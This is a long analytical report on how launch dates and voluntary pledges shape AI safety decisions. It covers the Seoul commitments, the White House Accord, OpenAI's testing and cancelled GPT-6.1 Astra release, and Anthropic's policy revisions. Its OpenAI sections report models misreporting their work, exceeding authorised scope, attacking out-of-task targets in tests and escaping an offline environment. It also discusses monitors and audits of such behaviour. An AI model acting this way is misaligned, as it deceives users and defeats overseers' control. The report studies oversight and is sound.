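The FDA's deadlines are a mild test of how a date affects a safety decision. Its reviewers don't profit from a drug's sales, and federal law keeps the drug off the market until they approve it. They can also meet the deadline by declining to approve the drug, which sends the work back to the company. If approvals made under these conditions still suffer from haste, there is reason to worry about a review in which a company's own staff decide whether its product is ready. A launch date is also harder to meet than a review deadline, because the company can meet it only by approving the launch.

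An AI company has more freedom than a drug regulator in one respect, because it can move its own launch date without risking the fees that pay its reviewers. It also has a reason to delay, since it may lose customers or face lawsuits if the product does harm. Whether it delays depends on who can order one and what they would lose by doing so.

The odds ratios from FDA drug reviews do not carry over to other gates. By the time a drug application arrives, human trials have typically lasted five to ten years and involved thousands of patients, so a hurried reviewer reads finished evidence too quickly. A developer who cuts testing short before an AI launch never produces the evidence that the remaining tests would have provided, which is a different and possibly larger loss.

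It would also be much harder to measure. A study would need about 140 products in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 15% rate of later problems from a 5% rate at the usual significance level. The drug researchers had a few hundred approvals, public dates and official records of later harm, and still could not agree. A single developer releases far fewer major products, so detecting even a threefold increase in risk from its record would take many years.

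Cohen and colleagues propose two remedies that don't depend on settling the cause. A regulator could limit each month's approvals to twice the average of the previous 11 months, or it could review drugs approved in a year-end rush again in January, before they go on sale. The second review would also work for a company gate, provided the product stays unreleased until people no longer working to the launch date have looked at the evidence again.

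## Voluntary AI pledges with dates: Seoul 2024 and the White House Accord

AI companies made dated safety promises to governments in Seoul in 2024 and in Washington in 2026, but neither agreement gave an outside reviewer the power to reject an AI system and keep it off the market. The FDA has that power over drugs. It can reject a drug on the day of its review deadline, and federal law then bars the drug from sale.

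### What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024 Britain and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit, the second in a series of international meetings on AI. Sixteen companies signed its Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral AI. Each agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks in time for the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

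The signatories also agreed on what a framework should contain. Each company would set thresholds at which the risk from a model became intolerable, explain how it would tell whether a model was close to them, and describe how it would keep the risk below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

Anyone could easily check the publication date by looking at the companies' websites on 10 February. Deciding whether a company has defined intolerable risk takes more judgement, even when its wording is fairly specific. In OpenAI's framework, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. An evaluator could test this by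 giving the model to one group of novices and only the older tools to another, although people could still disagree about what counts as "meaningful".

The Seoul promise therefore combined a dated milestone with an undated gate, for which each company wrote its own exit criterion.

### Who published, and what the documents contained

Anthropic had published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, just before the summit. Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Magic, an American start-up, published theirs in mid-2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, published theirs in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. The date probably did prompt these five companies to publish, since they had gone almost nine months without publishing anything.

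xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft on 10 February 2025 and gave itself three months to release a revised version, which made it due by 10 May. The final version is dated 20 August, more than three months late. The draft had given xAI something to show on the day of the summit, and missing the second date had no formal consequence.

In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve published frameworks. Two were from Magic and Nvidia, which had joined the pledge after the summit, so only ten of the original sixteen signatories were on the list. The list had no framework from Mistral, IBM or Samsung.

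METR also recorded which of nine common elements each framework contained. All twelve described safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a way to update the policy. The other six elements appeared in fewer frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of model weights from theft | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
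| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

Capability thresholds and halting conditions are closest to what companies promised at Seoul. Six frameworks had capability thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. A company could also define intolerable risk without capability thresholds, so a framework that lacks them does not prove that the company broke its promise.

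METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, so it has an interest in their success. Its table shows whether a framework mentions something, not how firmly the company commits to it. For example, xAI's final framework contains numerical thresholds, but xAI writes only that it "may utilize" them. A numerical threshold looks more exact than a verbal description, but it does not constrain a company that can choose not to use it.

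### The grades

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, published its assessment nine days after the deadline. It compared what companies had made public with the components of the Seoul promise and awarded letter grades. Ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly met every component. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The announcement refers readers to an online tracker for details of each rating and does not explain how the group turned its findings into grades.

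If ten companies fell short, the other six met every component, yet none scored above B-, so the grades must reflect quality as well as completeness. The Midas Project found vague and incomplete risk thresholds at every company, but it credited OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons and deceptive AI systems. Relying on public documents could be unfair to a company with good private procedures, but the companies' promises included publication.

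In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the non-profit SaferAI examined the documents in much more detail. They scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, giving a reason and supporting quotations for each of the 780 scores. The criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is responsible for the decisions.

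Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%. At least one AI company had already written down each of those practices, which answers the objection that the scale demands the impossible. The gap between the median and the best-practice score was widest for governance (a median of 20% against 75%), where companies can copy other industries, and narrowest for risk analysis (17% against 39%), where some of the methods do not exist yet.

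Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which was the main substantive promise at Seoul. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Most frameworks used phrases such as "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and left unclear who had the final say. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so if one lowered its standards, the others could follow without breaking their own rules. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

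The percentages are more precise than the judgements behind them, so a difference of two or three points between companies means little. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring was subjective, that they assessed whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that a company's practice may differ from its documents. One of them, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the framework that supplied the criteria. Weighted totals have the same weakness as averaged readiness levels, since a company can make up for an undefined risk limit with good marks for governance, so the scores for individual criteria are better evidence than the totals.

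### Weaker commitments and the companies' defence

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had revised their frameworks to make commitments weaker or less specific, without clear justification. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for limits on AI development, reported the same problem in its latest AI Safety Index. According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), the evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments, and no company scored above C+. The C+ cannot be compared with The Midas Project's B-, because the index covers many safety practices besides the frameworks.

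The companies can defend such changes by pointing to the frameworks, all twelve of which provide for updates. METR says developers may revise them as they learn more about the risks and improve their tests. This is reasonable because the first policies set rules for capabilities that no model yet had, and some of those rules were bound to be wrong. A company that could never relax a rule would also be reluctant to write a strict one. But a company can give the same explanation when it lowers a standard because a competitor is about to overtake it. Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders cannot easily tell these cases apart unless the company publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for them. A company that later weakens its framework has still kept the part of its Seoul promise that required publishing one by a set date.

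### Why thin frameworks may still be useful

Legislators can build on even a vague framework, and within about two years, documents that companies had promised voluntarily became part of the law in two large markets. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful models can show they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria.

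Legislators might have required something similar without the Seoul summit, since three leading developers already had policies. But companies that had none, such as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, also made commitments at the summit, and their published frameworks made it harder to argue that the requirement was impractical.

The legal requirement also gives companies a reason to write rules that are hard to break, since they can be fined for breaking their own rules. A promise to test models "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to test every model each month. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still unclear what would count as a violation under the California law. The European code partly addresses the problem of vague rules by requiring companies to define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This is much closer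 to an exit criterion than anything the Seoul deadline required.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the accord as voluntary in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), and notes that Trump called the approach "self-policing". President Joe Biden had set a precedent in 2023 by obtaining voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, but by 2026 the signatories had much more powerful models, and AI agents had recently been involved in cyber breaches.

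The White House accord, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), sets out four layers of protection. Each company will use internal controls to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and make sure they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will check that the controls work and that any problems get fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will also assess the controls, and an independent board committee will oversee everyone involved.

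This design has some strengths. It checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", which is a test of results, and it requires companies to fix the problems they find. But the Accord contained no dates.

The administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and announced several pledges with dates. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, took xAI's place on the list. According to Reuters, quoting the White House statement, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. They also promised to adopt minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording for the board review is weaker, since each company "will aim to" have an independent committee meet by that date to review its compliance.

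The gap between doing what the wording requires and having a control that works is wide in each case.

| Promise | Act that would satisfy the wording | Evidence that the control works | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, by 31 December | The company assigns some staff to the task | The team has found faults and made engineers fix them | The team's size, independence and power to delay a release |
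| External auditor, by 31 December | The company signs a contract | The auditor reports what it tested, what failed and what remains unfixed | Who qualifies, what access they get, when they report and who reads the report |
| Process for internal controls, by 31 December | The company announces a plan | In tests, the controls catch models that enter systems they should not | Which "critical areas" the plan covers and when the controls must be working |
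| Minimum internal standards, by 31 January | The company adopts a written standard | Test results meet a pass mark that the company set in advance | How high the minimum is and whether all six companies share it |
| Board committee review, aimed for by 31 January | The committee holds one meeting | Directors have seen the auditor's findings and acted on them | What counts as compliance and what happens if a company falls short |

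Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies have no deadline for completing an audit or fully implementing the safeguards, and face no clear penalty for missing a date. The dates apply only to steps that come before a working control: staff, a contract, a plan, a standard and a meeting.

### Hiring an auditor and getting an audit

A company can hire an auditor within four weeks, especially if it already works with outside testers, but four weeks is very little time to complete an audit. Suppose a company has a monitoring system that flags any attempt by a model to enter a computer system outside its assigned task. If an auditor plants 50 such attempts and the monitoring system flags them all, it could still be missing almost 6% of attempts (at 95% confidence). To get even this modest result, the auditor needs access to the company's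 systems, realistic test cases and permission to report a failure.

The order of the dates makes the task harder. The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing what it will be auditing against. The auditor could use its expertise to help write the standards, but it would later be judging its own work. The board committee would then meet by the end of January to review compliance, with an auditor that might have started only weeks earlier. The committee could confirm that the company had hired an auditor, but it would probably have few findings to discuss.

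Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, although she is chief executive of Schellman, which sells AI assurance services, and would benefit from stricter rules about who can do this work. QinetiQ was independent of BAE but still signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading BAE's reports. California has begun to address this problem with laws signed in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors. The Accord calls for an "independent" auditor but includes no such process.

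The Accord says the companies will meet to establish standards and best practices, which would make their results easier to compare. But Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. If each company writes its own standard to avoid that risk, all six could meet the January date with different minimum standards.

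### What can be said for the Accord's dates

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the Accord "a significant positive step" and said that the companies' commitment to controls and audits should give people more confidence in the technology. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), reported that the December meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The dates improve on the September text in one respect. Without them, a company could have said indefinitely that it was looking for an auditor, but after 31 December a journalist can ask for the auditor's name and treat silence as a sign that the company has not hired one. A company has to hire an auditor before it can be audited, so an early hiring date is sensible if a date for the report follows.

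The promises may have some legal force even though the Accord is voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the four officials who lead the task force. The commission would have a much clearer case against a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor than against one whose auditor did little. Legal pressure would therefore work best at getting companies to hire an auditor, which is already the easiest part of the promise to keep.

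The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law, and Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same principles. The task force has 120 days from 4 October to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around 1 February 2027, the day after the second set of dates. By then the task force could record which companies had hired an auditor and whose board committee had met, but it would have had little time to find out whether the controls worked.

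The dates do not stop a company from releasing a model either. The company with the 1 June launch could hire its auditor in December, adopt a standard in January and release the model on schedule, even if the auditor had not finished or had found that the controls failed. The companies at Seoul did promise not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below their own thresholds. The Accord's dates would be more useful if each company also had to set a date for its first audit report and publish the number of serious findings still open. BAE never told the ministry how many hazards it had left open on the Nimrod, and a signed contract with an auditor would not show how many remain open on an AI model.

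## OpenAI: launch dates, safety tests and a dated research goal

OpenAI signed both the Seoul commitments and the White House Accord. Under both, the company itself decides whether a model is ready for release, and it has repeatedly had to decide shortly before a planned launch. In 2024 and 2025, employees and outside testers complained that OpenAI allowed too little time for safety tests. In September 2026, it cancelled a launch because of its test results.

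### The GPT-4o launch in May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024. The launch was an early trial of OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which was then five months old. The framework's first version covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

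Two months after the launch, the Washington Post published *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (2024). Its unnamed sources said that OpenAI's leaders had set the May date and that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the new tests to meet it. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. The testing took one week, and the company had invited staff to a launch party before it began.

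OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It said it had run extensive internal and external tests and had held back some features for further safety work. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that the team had completed the tests, but that this was not the best way to do them.

The two sides therefore agree that the team finished the tests in a week, but disagree about whether a week was enough. The party is weaker evidence than it looks, since companies plan launches ahead and can cancel a party. It matters more whether anyone would have postponed the launch after a bad result, but that situation did not arise. OpenAI's safety report, published in August, rated the model's overall risk as medium, the highest rating at which the framework then allowed a release.

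Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), resigned the week GPT-4o launched. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his complaint about the company's priorities over several years. His complaint makes the employees' account of pressure more believable but does not show that the GPT-4o tests missed anything.

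### Shorter tests in 2025

By April 2025, outside testers were making the same complaint. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, by Cristina Criddle (Financial Times, 2025), reported that staff and outside groups now had days for work that had taken months. OpenAI had allowed six months for testing GPT-4, which it released in 2023, but some people testing its upcoming model, o3, had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

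Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI also said automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

A simple model shows how much depends on that efficiency. Suppose testers take 60 days on average to find a particular dangerous capability, with the same chance of finding it each day. They would have a 95% chance of finding it in 180 days, but only an 11% chance in seven. If automation let them do ten times as much each day, their chance in seven days would rise to 69%. Automation can plausibly speed up existing tests tenfold or more, but it helps less when testers must first work out what an unfamiliar model can do.

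### What the Preparedness Framework requires

Four days after Criddle's article, OpenAI published the second version of the Preparedness Framework. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Before a release, staff must test the model for these capabilities and report the results. If it reaches the "High" level in any of them, they must also show that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

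This is a gate with written conditions, but the framework sets no minimum period for testing. The advisory group could accept a week of automated tests or ask for months of expert work. Without a minimum period, a fixed launch date can determine how much evidence the group sees, although a minimum would not guarantee good tests.

OpenAI can also lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Those conditions make it harder to relax the requirements quietly, but the clause still makes OpenAI's standard depend partly on its least careful competitor, a weakness that Stelling and colleagues found in several companies' frameworks.

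The new version also dropped persuasion from the tracked risks, so OpenAI would handle it mainly through rules on how people may use its products. GPT-4o had received its highest risk rating for persuasion, so the change removed the category that had come closest to blocking that launch. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that "downgrading deception" was a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Another researcher, unaffiliated with OpenAI and speaking anonymously, thought the change reasonable because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. That is a better reason than the F-35 board recorded for most of its downgrades, but a risk can be serious even if it is hard to test for.

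Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again by August 2026, after its GPT-6 Astra model came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity.

### The automated research intern

OpenAI has also set a dated goal for its models' capabilities. Meeting it does not make a model safer, but the goal shows how a company can set a deadline, define the target and then declare the target met without an outside judge.

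In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced internal goals of having an "automated AI research intern", running on hundreds of thousands of graphics processors, by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that the company "may totally fail". In the post, he did not specify which tasks the intern would have to complete, how often it would have to succeed or how much help it could have. The number of processors measures how much computing power OpenAI would use, so it could not supply those criteria.

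On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and "people still set our research priorities".

That is a sensible description of an intern, and much more specific than the announcement. Altman's post had not set a standard that anyone could check, so OpenAI did not necessarily lower its standard. But because the company published its definition with the result, outsiders cannot tell whether it hit the target it had in mind eleven months earlier. They would have had no basis for objecting to a stricter or looser definition either.

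Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. The agents therefore completed fewer than half of the successful tasks alone, and an even smaller share of all attempts once failures are counted. If 60% of attempts succeeded, for example, the agents completed fewer than 30% without help. These tasks were also shorter than the "few days" in OpenAI's definition, and longer ones may well need more help. Human interns need supervision too, so the figures fit the word "intern" better than "automated".

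The Preparedness Framework treats much the same ability as a danger. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level for self-improvement if its effect, relative to 2024, equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, as its first publicly available model to reach High in this category, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI*. The release came about ten weeks after OpenAI declared that it had met its research intern goal.

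The two announcements are compatible, because a mid-career engineer can do more than an intern and OpenAI may use stronger models internally than it sells. But the incentives differ, because a company gains prestige by meeting a research goal early, while crossing a danger threshold early brings extra safeguards and possibly a delay. OpenAI made both judgements itself, so outsiders would learn more if it used the same tests for both and published the scores.

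### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) calls this a rare instance of an AI developer halting a release over safety. OpenAI was already under scrutiny because its agents had broken into outside computer systems that summer. In September it had also paused training of its most capable models after an agent reached a public chatbot from a supposedly offline environment. That incident involved a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

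OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of two results. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, not always telling users truthfully what it had or had not done. It also exceeded its "scope authorization" by going ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

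Jain described this as a trade-off. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. A model that keeps trying is more useful, but it may also try things its user never authorised.

Two tests of whether AI models stay within bounds ranked GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in opposite orders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test that gave models a difficult or impossible task to see whether they would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. The UK's AI Security Institute tested both models in simulated cyberattacks with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

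The tests used different tasks and conditions, so their results don't contradict each other. They do show that "stays within scope" is too vague to be an exit criterion. A company could choose the test on which its model scores 0% and truthfully report a pass. In September, by contrast, bad results led OpenAI to stop a product it had planned to sell within weeks.

It is not publicly clear who made the decision. Jain explained it, and press reports attribute it to OpenAI as a whole. Under the April 2025 framework, the company's leadership makes the final decision on a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. The word "may" leaves it unclear whether those bodies examine every release.

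It matters who decided because there were also commercial reasons to stop. According to the AI newsletter thezvi, Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Customers dislike software that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions. The episode is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model with faults its customers would notice, but weaker evidence that it would hold back one that customers would love but that could help someone attack a power grid.

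### The cost of stopping

The cancelled release set OpenAI back less than it might have. On 29 September, the day after the announcement, it released another new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. Its annual conference for software developers was the same day, so it still had something new to offer them. OpenAI also hoped to save much of the work on GPT-6.1 Astra by reusing its base model, the product of the first and broadest stage of training, and training it further for later versions.

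OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after cancelling its predecessor, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If GPT-6.2 replaced the October release, customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for a new Astra, depending on the intended date. The cancellation was still a sacrifice, because its rival Anthropic had launched a strong new model, Claude Opus 5.5, six days before OpenAI cancelled. But a company with a single product and no replacement would have found it much harder to cancel a release.

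Pausing training may hurt a company more, because it delays every later model. OpenAI said that its September pause set it back against competitors and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI wants shared standards so that more cautious companies are not at a disadvantage. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called holding back the model a good decision in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). But she doubted that the public could trust any leading company to weigh risks properly with "a competitor breathing down their neck".

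### David Robinson's criticism

Five days after the cancellation, David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had worked at the company for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He wrote that OpenAI was failing to take the care he thought necessary as "the company sprints from one launch to the next", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

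Robinson objected mainly to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding problems and then strengthening the safeguards. He accepted that this had worked for chatbots, but thought that for agents that can act in the world it made periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures would grow with the models' abilities. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he compared AI with commercial flight, where a tired mechanic can check the wrong box without causing a disaster because other safeguards catch the mistake. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

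OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. It also pointed to better real-time monitoring and its growing work with outside evaluators, according to Mint.

Robinson was well placed to see how launch schedules affected safety reports. He was a less direct witness to the quality of the tests, since he was neither a programmer nor a data scientist, as Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* notes. He had also hired a public relations firm, so he was campaigning as well as reporting what he saw. But Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct" in a comment quoted by thezvi. Achiam agreed that AI had not adopted enough safety engineering from other fields. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as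 "roon", defended iterative deployment as a "massive success", arguing that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, OpenAI will have learned this by releasing models.

Good evidence also supports the company's reply. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the July break-in at Hugging Face, another AI company. It held back a larger training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August once new safety and security requirements were in place. Constantin estimated that OpenAI's new monitoring required about 20% extra computing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, proposed that developers prepare safety cases before continuing to train their most advanced models.

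These measures show that OpenAI can pause training or cancel a launch, but Robinson complained mainly about how careful it is when it goes ahead. The training pauses followed incidents, which fits his description of a company that repairs its safeguards after they fail. GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against that description, because OpenAI found the fault in testing and cancelled the launch. But one cancelled launch can't show how thoroughly the company tested the 12 launches Robinson worked on.

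He left partly because he thought the pace made it nearly impossible to change the culture from inside, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. It acknowledged that the new requirements slowed its launches, but it still released GPT-6.2 Astra only 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. Whether that was too fast depends on what the tests covered and how long the testers had. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing when it set each launch date, when testing began and when the testers reported.

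## Anthropic's dated safety goals and how each was closed

Anthropic publishes its dated safety goals with their original wording and a log of its changes to them, so readers can follow each goal from announcement to closure. Nearly all of the evidence, however, comes from Anthropic itself.

### A gate without a date

The goals grew out of Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The original version, from September 2023, tied safeguards to model capabilities rather than dates. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone create a biological weapon, Anthropic promised to have a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), in place or pause development and deployment. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it understood more capable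 models better.

This design has an advantage over a calendar date, because the safeguards come due sooner if models improve faster than expected. But Anthropic also decided what the conditions meant and changed them several times.

The policy required Anthropic to repeat its tests every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy updates page that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that the extra time had improved them. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the three-month cycle had forced staff to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. That is a good reason to relax a deadline, though a longer interval also gives models more time to gain capabilities between tests.

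Anthropic had also promised to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. This would have set the standard before the company had a model that might fail it. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped the promise, saying that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It committed instead to reconsidering all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The new rule may be more practical, but it allows Anthropic to write the next tests after seeing what its models can do.

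On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard for preventing the theft of model weights, which took effect later that month. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working secretly for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic described this as a minor revision to a footnote.

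Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It considered them more likely to gain access to such a model through a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. Anthropic added that few of its employees could steal a model. The argument is partly persuasive, but one thief who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model. The number of potential thieves therefore matters less than the chance that any of them acts, and the change log contains no estimate of that chance.

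The log also contains no discovery about insiders that would explain the timing. Anthropic had last revised the list of attackers seven months earlier. The log does not show whether Anthropic's defences met the old wording in May. If they did not, the change let the company avoid delaying the launch or breaking its promise; otherwise, it made no difference to the launch.

### Version 3.0 and the pause commitment

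In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy and dropped its commitment to pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptably low. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it added that capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. It also doubted that one company could build the safeguards for the highest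 levels. The research organisation RAND had described its SL5 security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to conclude that its models were dangerous. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, that declaring a high threshold crossed would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to show how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later,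 version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. However, Anthropic had already published a sabotage risk report on the model, although by its own determination the policy did not require one.

The pause commitment had never been absolute. The first version let Anthropic loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency". The second extended this to cases where a competitor was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, but they still think that dropping the commitment makes the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, since breaking an explicit promise would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators.

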